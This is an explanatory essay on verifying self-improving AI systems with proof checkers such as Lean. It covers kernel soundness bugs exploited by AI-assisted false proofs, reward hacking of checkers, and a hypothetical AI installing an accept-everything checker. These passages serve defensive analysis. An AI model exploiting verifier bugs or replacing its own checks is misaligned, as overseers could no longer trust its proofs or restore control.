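Lean's basic rules are probably the safest part to trust. Hales cites a 1997 result showing how to translate a logic like Lean's into ordinary set theory with some inaccessible cardinals, the same kind of extra assumption that supports a long chain of successors. A contradiction in that set theory would be a crisis for mathematics too.

However, proofs can add axioms of their own. One shortcut in Lean lets a proof run compiled code and accept the output as a fact, which Lean records as an additional axiom. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a case where the compiled code disagreed with Lean's logic. For one unusual input, the logic defined the result of a text-handling function as the empty string, but the compiled function returned the whole text. A proof that used both results could conclude that an empty string equals a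 non-empty one. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Trail of Bits obtained a "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem only a few lines long.

The remedy is to have Lean list the axioms a proof depends on. The false proof depended on four axioms, while Claude's proof uses only Lean's three standard ones. A gate can reject any proof that needs an axiom outside a short approved list.

### The checker's kernel

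Proof assistants are large programs, so their designers let only a small part, called the kernel, determine what counts as proved. The design goes back to Edinburgh LCF in the 1970s. *50 years of proof assistants* explains that LCF's programming language allowed new theorems to be created only by applying rules of inference to axioms or other theorems, whatever the rest of the software did.

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar, one of CakeML's developers, published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that he had produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even, and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. Kumar's proof was false. It exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, which failed to check part of certain complicated data types. The developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving a report of the bug, according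 to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that the false proof had also passed nanoda, an independently written checker. Nanoda didn't have the same bug, but the proof exploited a different one there, according to Lean's release notes (2026).

Three more routes to a false proof turned up by September, all reported by Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who used the company's internal models. One involved equality. The kernel remembered which expressions it had found equal and chained these results together, so that if A matched B and B matched C, it treated A and C as equal. But its equality test can miss some equal pairs and doesn't support such chaining, so the answer to one question came to depend on which questions came before. The Lean (2026) notes for the September release make it possible to compare the two checkers:

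| Fault in Lean | Effect on nanoda |
|---|---|
| Unchecked part of a data type (July) | Lacked this fault but accepted the same false proof because of another |
| Chained equalities (September) | Rejected both attacks |
| Unclear case treated as harmless (September) | Accepted the false proof too |
| Overflowing memory counter (September) | Unaffected, since nanoda doesn't run on Lean's own support software |

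A second checker helps, but less so when someone is looking for an invalid proof that both will accept. Lean's developers have responded by adding checks to the kernel and encouraging more independent kernels. A presentation from Lean (2026) lists kernels in three programming languages and a public site that hosts them, so that disagreements between them expose bugs.

All three September faults needed deliberately constructed input, so they did not threaten a mathematician checking her own work. They matter a great deal when a system submits proofs about its own rewrites, because a gate can safely accept proofs regardless of who wrote them only if the checker has no faults for the author to find.

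An AI-written Lean file is risky even before the kernel checks it, because it can contain programs that run while Lean reads the file. These programs can even change what the command for stating a theorem does. The recommended tool, Comparator, provides a mathematically defined interface for proofs. It processes the file in isolation and exports the definitions and proofs as plain data, then compares the theorem's statement with one from a trusted file and has the kernel check the data. Comparator did not stop the Collatz proof, but it did stop an attack using another kernel bug from July, which Lean (2026) credits to Patrick Hulin and GPT-5.6 Sol, because that attack needed a hostile program running alongside the kernel.

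If developers train a model by rewarding it whenever the checker accepts its proof, the model may learn to exploit the checker's bugs, because acceptance is only a proxy for truth. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, two researchers bet $256 on whether, within a year, an AI-generated Lean proof will pass Comparator and mislead experienced users for at least 48 hours. Max expects this to happen and argues that reinforcement learning consistently produces models that cheat. Thomas also expects cheating, but he bets against Max because he thinks the tricks will be brittle and experts can inspect a suspicious proof in many ways. Even if Thomas wins, his argument is limited reassurance about an automatic gate, because a gate that accepts rewrites within minutes doesn't give experts two days to examine each proof.

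### The meaning of the statement

A checker confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement is the one people had in mind. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but allows a, b and c to be 0. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false, and people discover the mistake when they cannot prove it. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous because it can still be proved, so no failed proof reveals the mistake.

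In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, of which about 290 came with Lean code. For around 38 of these, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra from 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but someone who knew only that "the proof is checked in Lean" could easily assume that Lean had checked the paper's main theorem.

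Reading the statement can itself be a big job. The one for finite simple groups takes only a few lines, but it depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked those of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptions that belong to no family. He considers the existence of the proof to be the best evidence that the statement is right. If a definition described the wrong group, the list would probably lack a real one, so the theorem would be false and unprovable. (A definition loose enough to include every group would make the theorem trivial, so this evidence has limits.)

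Specifications for software often lack this protection. If someone mistakenly writes the pump's limit in gallons instead of liters, the theorem allows about 38 liters a minute and is easier to prove than the correct one.

People should therefore write or approve the statement themselves, and the gate should compare the submitted statement with theirs. For Fermat's theorem, Anthropic used a comparator to confirm that Claude had proved the version in Lean's main mathematical library, which human experts maintain. A new system may have no such library, and reviewing a few thousand lines of definitions may take the most work of any part of the guarantee.

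### The model of the programming language

A proof about a program relies on an accurate description of what each instruction does. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* tested this assumption on lean-zip by having a Claude agent attack it with more than 105 million automatically generated runs. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found one in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every compiled Lean program uses.

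In Lean's logic, a program can request any amount of memory. The runtime added a small number to the amount requested, and for an enormous request the sum wrapped around to a tiny number, as a − b did in the faulty rewrite of the three-line program. The program then received too little memory and wrote past the end of it. The author submitted a fix, but a more lasting fix is to prove that the runtime matches the logic's description of it.

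The agent also made lean-zip crash with a file whose listed size was gigantic and false. The code that reads such files had no proof. Products often combine verified and unverified code, and the label "verified" can hide which parts are which. Symbolic Software (2026) reported five vulnerabilities in libraries from Cryspen, a company known for formally verified cryptography, and the two are now in an open dispute.

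### Compilers, libraries and chips

The checker is also a program, so faults in the code it depends on can make it accept a false proof. In the September memory-counter fault, Lean miscounted how many parts of the program were using a piece of data. It could then reuse that memory too early, and an attacker could exploit this to get a false theorem accepted. The kernel's rules of logic were not involved. The same release dropped support for older versions of a library for arithmetic on large numbers, because their bugs could also lead to false results.

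A verified compiler such as CakeML removes much of this risk, but it still depends on a model of the processor. No standard model of a processor's instructions includes Rowhammer, an attack in which a program accesses some memory cells so often that bits flip in neighboring cells. Running the checker on several kinds of machine makes such an attack harder, since it would have to succeed on all of them. This also guards against ordinary hardware errors.

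### Checkers that come with a proof

Several groups have tried to remove the kernel from the trusted base by proving it correct. Candle is a version of HOL Light, a proof assistant with a fairly simple logic. Its developers proved in HOL4 that every theorem Candle produces is true under the standard meaning of that logic, and the verified CakeML compiler extends this guarantee to Candle's machine code. Candle's users must still trust HOL4's check of that proof, the definition of the logic, the processor and the statement of each theorem.

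Lean4Lean is a Lean checker written in Lean, and its developers are trying to prove in Lean that it is correct. They had not finished when Max and Thomas made their bet, and one of the last gaps was the treatment of the kind of data types that the Collatz proof exploited. The correctness proof also needs a definition of Lean's logic, and Thomas complains that the only complete definition is whatever the kernel accepts. One interim solution is to translate Lean proofs into a simpler logic and check them with a verified kernel for that logic.

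MetaRocq does something similar for a large part of Rocq. Its proof assumes that every calculation in Rocq's logic eventually stops. Rocq cannot prove this assumption, because it would then prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out. *Papers with computer-checked proofs* (Bernstein, 2025) notes that Harrison dealt with the same limit in 2006. HOL Light checked his proof that its basic logic is consistent, but the proof assumes that a large cardinal exists. Verification can therefore replace trust in thousands of lines of code with trust in a few mathematical assumptions that many people have examined for much longer than the code.

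### Replacing the checker

A self-improving system may want a faster checker. Let V be the present checker, T the logic it checks proofs in, and V′ the proposed replacement. The system could install V′ if V accepts a proof that

for every text x and statement s, if V′ accepts x as a proof of s, then T proves s.

The condition doesn't require x itself to be a proof in T, so V′ may accept a new and much shorter format. It also doesn't refer to whether T's theorems are true, so it avoids the Löbian obstacle.

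A checker that rejects everything meets this condition. If the pump installed one, it could never change again, even to get a better checker. Before switching, the system should therefore test V′ on its stock of old proofs, converted to the new format if necessary. Conversion can take a lot of work. Computational Complexity (2026) reports that theorems written for one version of Lean might break in the next, and that people constantly had to update the libraries until the language stabilized. If V′ meets the condition, the old theorems remain true even when their proofs no longer run, but nobody can reuse those proofs for the next rewrite.

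A checker with a stronger logic is harder to justify. A new rule that only shortens proofs is acceptable, because anything proved with it also has a longer proof in T. A new axiom that allows proofs of statements unprovable in T would violate the condition, so people outside the system would have to decide whether to accept it.

The greatest danger is that one mistake could become permanent. Suppose the pump had used Lean's kernel in early July 2026, and the AI system proposing rewrites had discovered the Collatz bug. The system could have used it to "prove" the condition for a V′ that accepts everything. Lean's developers repaired their kernel later that month, but the pump would already have switched to V′, so the fault would have remained, like Thompson's hidden password.

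Replacing the checker should therefore require stronger evidence than other rewrites. People could require several independent checkers, at least one of them verified, to accept the proof, and could check it again whenever someone fixes a bug in one of those checkers. They would also need a way to restore the old checker from outside, on hardware that the new checker can't control.

Often the system wouldn't need to replace V. It could use any fast, unverified checker while searching for a proof and send only the finished proof to V, much as CryptOpt verifies only the final version of its code. The case for replacing V is strong only when finished proofs grow too large for V to check, as the Fermat proof did for Buzzard's computer.

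## The research needed before such guarantees are achievable

Many parts of a provably safe self-improving system exist, but nobody has combined them, even for software with a completely clear purpose. Some of the missing research depends on other missing research. For example, efficient ways to update a proof are of little use if its specification is wrong. It makes sense to begin with a problem that needs few new components, such as the one Chlipala has proposed.

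### A compiler that searches for its own improvements

Chlipala's challenge is to build a compiler that

- can compile itself;
- uses parallel computing, on the scale familiar from deep learning, to find better code;
- has a proof that it translates correctly and also meets whatever other requirements turn out to matter, such as secrecy.

CakeML compiles itself, and Conoly and colleagues proved that a compiler preserves secrecy, but neither project searches through large numbers of alternative programs. CryptOpt does, but it can't compile itself.

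Parallel search has the least precedent, since few compilers rely on it heavily. It also makes secrecy harder to prove. Suppose a company runs the compiler as a service for customers who want to keep their source code confidential. Two processors look for a fast translation of Alice's program, and the service returns the first good one. On an idle machine, processor 1 finishes first and Alice gets version X. If Bob is compiling a large program at the same time, processor 1 slows down, so processor 2 finishes first and Alice gets version Y. Both versions are correct, but Alice can tell from hers whether Bob was busy. Timing each candidate on the actual processor, as CryptOpt does, has the same weakness, because Bob's work affects the measurements.

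The company could give each customer a separate machine, but that is expensive. It could instead choose the winner by a rule that doesn't use timing, but it would then lose the measurements that made CryptOpt's code fast.

A convincing result would be a series of compilers, each faster than the last, with one theorem that covers all of them and accounts for leaks. Chlipala likes this problem partly because better compilers would save AI companies a lot of hardware and a failed experiment is unlikely to hurt anyone.

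### Describing the software that already exists

A proof about a compiler needs exact definitions of the source language and the processor, but for most software in use these are missing or incomplete. *Escaping the Quicksand* (Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod, draft, July 2026) gives an example from the C compiler GCC. One stage of GCC takes into account how a program obtained a memory address, while a later stage treats the address as a plain number. These assumptions are incompatible because they allow different optimizations. No fast high-level language has a satisfactory definition of what can happen when parallel parts of a program share memory with only loose coordination. That gap could affect a proof about Chlipala's parallel search.

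They want to rebuild computing on precise specifications, but gradually, because replacing everything at once is infeasible. Engineers would first use specifications to improve their tests, then add proofs where they want more assurance. They doubt that AI will solve the problem by itself, because when code is easier to produce, programs get larger and contain more mistakes, which attackers can also use AI to find.

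Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod estimate that this research would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, which is more than a typical government research program provides but tiny compared with spending on AI. There are other obstacles too. Each past success took a substantial group many years, no single company would benefit enough from a better definition of C to pay for one, and industry is hiring the researchers away at many times their academic salaries.

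A new self-improving system could avoid C by using a language with a clean definition, such as CakeML. It would still need part of this work, because it would run on an existing processor and probably communicate over an existing network.

### Showing that a specification says what people meant

The tests that Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod have in mind use the specification as a "test oracle", which means that a computer can check whether the specification allows any given recorded behavior of a system. In the example of the pump whose limit someone wrote in gallons instead of liters, an old log might show the pump running at 20 liters a minute. If the owners know that this was a fault, they will notice that the specification allows it. If no pump has ever exceeded 10 liters a minute, the logs can't reveal the mistake, and someone has to think of the case.

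AI could help people think of such cases. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of a program at the British research agency ARIA, Ammann observes that as proofs become easier, trust depends more on the specifications and the assumptions around them. The program funds tools that help people put their goals into words and that search for counterexamples and hidden assumptions. It also supports work on how groups who disagree about acceptable risks could agree on one specification.

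No proof can settle this, so success has to be measured. Researchers could plant 100 known mistakes in realistic specifications and count how many the reviewers find with a given tool. Finding 95 would be encouraging, though the mistakes people make naturally may be harder to spot than the planted ones.

### Which restrictions restore which guarantees

Once people can state a property, they need to know which rewrites to allow. We already know, for example, that a time limit on programs makes a perfect check possible and that a fixed outside checker avoids the Löbian obstacle. But these results come from separate papers that make different assumptions and rarely report how much improvement a system gives up. A useful survey would list each restriction with the guarantee it provides and the improvement given up.

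RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, plans to map what is achievable under explicit assumptions. Its founders are the cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan and the AI researcher Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's safety team to start it. They also want to know which guarantees still hold when people combine systems. Even a simple guarantee can fail, since two pumps that each keep to a limit of 10 liters a minute can together deliver 20 to the same tank. RESI hasn't chosen topics for its working groups yet, so it is too early to judge the plan by results.

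The map would help with another open problem, how fast the true score can fall while a proxy score rises. Suppose that no rewrite can change the outcome of more than 2 tasks out of 1,000, and that people run a slow, reliable evaluation after every 50 rewrites. Then the system can start failing at most 100 tasks before they notice. It is unclear which restrictions on rewrites would guarantee the 2-task limit for an AI agent, because one edited instruction can affect everything the agent does. The bound also depends on a reliable evaluation, and a more useful theorem would bound the loss when the evaluation is imperfect and the proposer adapts to it.

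### Keeping proofs and safeguards up to date

A system that changes often needs proofs that take little work to update. The goal is for that work to depend on the size of the change rather than the size of the system. Suppose a proof consists of 10,000 smaller results, and each rewrite affects 20 of them. Over 1,000 rewrites, checking every result each time takes 10 million checks, while checking only the affected results takes 20,000.

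ARIA is funding a database that would store programs, specifications and proofs as linked objects instead of text files. Many AI agents could each work on their own copy, and the database would accept a change only if it came with any required proof. When two changes conflict, the database would identify the requirement they violate.

Such a database has to store the results of earlier checks, which is risky. One of the faults found in Lean's kernel in September 2026 came from storing and combining earlier results. If the database failed to track a dependency, it could keep a theorem that was no longer true. Occasionally rechecking everything with a simple, separate checker would catch this.

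Safeguards without proofs go out of date too. Pu and colleagues found that studies of systems that revise their own method of improvement concentrate on gains in ability, and seldom also test whether the same system still obeys its constraints and whether people can still intervene effectively. They recommend continuing from one version with the old method and, separately, with the revised one, on equal budgets. In a good experiment, researchers would also plant a fault, such as the instruction to skip security-certificate checks, repair it, and let the system go on improving to see whether the repair lasts. There is little evidence of this kind so far.

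For robots, the first step is to show that self-improvement can be recursive, meaning that one round of improvement makes the system better at improving itself in the next. Luo and colleagues report that the physical studies they reviewed have yet to isolate any gain due to recursion, and they specify a two-round experiment that could do so.

### Neural networks designed with their proofs

Proofs about neural networks come late in the order because they need most of the other pieces, including a specification and a description of the network's surroundings. Ammann hopes to make these proofs easier with certificates, which are compact mathematical objects that imply a property and are much easier to check than to find.

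Suppose a network controls the pump, the tank contains 1,000 liters, and the owners want it to reach 3,000. People draw at most 8 liters a minute. The certificate is the shortfall, 3,000 minus the current level. If the network pumps at least 9 liters a minute whenever there is a shortfall, the shortfall decreases by at least 1 liter a minute and is gone within 2,000 minutes. The verifier only has to confirm that the network's output is at least 9 for every level below 3,000, without tracking the tank over those 2,000 minutes. Existing tools can do this for a small network.

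Engineers call a quantity like this shortfall a Lyapunov function. For complicated systems nobody can write one by hand, but researchers can train a second network to act as one and then check it. Ammann mentions a power grid controlled by a neural network as a case where an ordinary proof may be infeasible. A certified controller for a real grid, with a certificate that engineers could retrain and recheck after every update, would be a major success. It would not help with a chatbot, because nobody knows what quantity should decrease as a conversation goes well.

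### How ARIA changed its plan

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. Its original, bolder aim was to show that the most advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verifiable "gatekeeper".

Nora Ammann, who now directs the program, gives two reasons for the change. The first is that AI progressed faster than ARIA had expected. ARIA therefore cancelled the program's machine-learning part and moved the £18 million set aside for it to tools for modeling and proof. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that a broader toolkit for the next generation of AI now seemed more valuable than specialized AI systems that could use the tools. The second reason is that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely to come in time.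 The program now tries to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. David Dalrymple, who led the original program and the paper on guaranteed safe AI, has become its technical adviser, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page.

An earlier American military program provided good evidence that verified software can resist attacks. Verified components such as the seL4 kernel withstood a long series of deliberate attacks, including attacks on a helicopter that carries people. ARIA's most ambitious project is a common mathematical language for models that mix software, physics, chance and neural networks. Ammann compares it to the 1970 theory behind today's databases.

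Moving the £18 million looks right in hindsight, since general-purpose models have become very good at writing proofs. But the new aim is to use verified software to make the rest of the world harder for a powerful AI system to damage, whereas a gatekeeper would restrict what the system itself can do. Somebody else would now have to build the case for gatekeepers.

### Research time and forecasts

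*Is Recursive Self-Improvement now inevitable?* quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, as giving a probability of 60% or more that AI research with no human involvement will happen by the end of 2028. By then an AI system could plausibly build its own successor. Forecasts from AI companies deserve some suspicion. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic commissioned METR's report on its research speed and was about to sell shares to the public. Still, METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed makes Clark's date hard to dismiss.

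Suppose the work that Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod describe would have taken six years at the old pace. If it started now and AI doubled the pace of this work too, it would finish at the end of 2029, a year after Clark's date. To finish by Clark's date, it would have to go at three times the old pace.

AI probably speeds up some of this research by much more than that. Proofs that used to take decades of labor now take weeks, so the compiler challenge and low-effort proof repair could plausibly be finished by 2028. Agreeing on definitions, finding out what people want and watching real equipment fail will not speed up nearly as much. ARIA's approach also relies on AI agents, and Ammann lists as an open question whether the most advanced models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

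When RESI addresses whether its approach is fast enough, it begins with "It has to be", which is a statement of need. Its better argument is that definitions and impossibility results can help current systems without waiting for one big breakthrough. It also notes that modern cryptography advanced quickly at times. But cryptographers could define mathematically what an attacker can do, which is much harder to do for an AI system that deals with people.

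### Whether to wait for the guarantees

AI Safety Connect and two other organizations called for limits on recursive self-improvement in *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026). Four days later, in *We must pressure AI companies*, a statement for the Future of Life Institute, Brakel (2026) urged countries to press companies to limit it immediately, "until the research to make it safe has been done". Brakel's statement doesn't define when that research would be complete. For a compiler, a theorem could show that the research is complete, but there is no agreed list of results that would show this for a general AI system.

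The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* aims to work out when companies should stop or slow down. The institute notes that there is no consensus on which signals should lead to closer monitoring or a pause, and wants to agree on thresholds with developers, evaluators and governments. It has an initial grant of $875,000 for this work. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks how to tell routine AI development from true self-improvement and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. One sensible line would separate rewrites that come with a proof that they meet a complete specification, such as a faster compiler, from changes to a model's weights.

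Agreeing on conditions for everything else may be very hard. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes a working group that tried in October 2026. Its list ranged from fixing security holes to preventing AI from taking over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks the members were picturing different outcomes. Some imagined a much stronger version of today's AI, others an AI that builds its own factories, and others one whose thinking people couldn't follow at all.

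Many people in and around AI companies expect to proceed with partial assurance and have AI do the remaining safety research. Conitzer welcomes AI's help with this research but objects to handing over all of it. The last piece of safety work people do would then be the AI system that takes over the research, and they would have to get that system right without understanding the dangers well.

He also analyzes two rivals who each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. Each rival that starts gains a benefit of 1 and causes expected damage r to both. If both start, each ends up with 1 − 2r. If only one does, it gets 1 − r and its rival gets −r. If neither does, both get 0.

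| r | Each gets if both start | A lone starter gets | Its rival gets | Best choice for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | −1/4 | Start, and both gain |
| 3/4 | −1/2 | 1/4 | −3/4 | Start, and both lose |
| 3/2 | −2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | Don't start |

When r is 3/4, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player does better by starting, whatever the other does, but both would prefer that neither started. The same is true for any r between 1/2 and 1.

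According to the table, partial assurance can leave both rivals worse off. Suppose safety research reduces r from 3/2 to 3/4. Self-improvement is then half as dangerous, but both rivals start it and lose 1/2 each, whereas before neither would have started. Without an agreement between the rivals, the research helps only if it brings r below 1/2.

The result changes if two processes are no more dangerous than one, for example because such processes either always end in disaster or never do. Each rival then gets 1 − r if both start. If r is 3/2, neither would start alone, but if one does, the other loses 1/2 by joining and 3/2 by holding back. Conitzer compares them to neighbors in a house that may be extremely flammable, each of whom lights candles only because the other does. In this version, reducing r to 3/4 makes both rivals better off, since both start and each gets 1/4. He expects the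 truth to lie between the two versions, and he doubts that anyone understands the risks well enough to know r.

The two versions also call for different agreements. In the flammable house, each rival is content to hold back as long as it can be sure that the other does, so hardware verification might be enough. Brakel wants countries to invest in such verification as the basis for a deal that includes China and the United States. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each rival gains by breaking the agreement, so the agreement would also need penalties.
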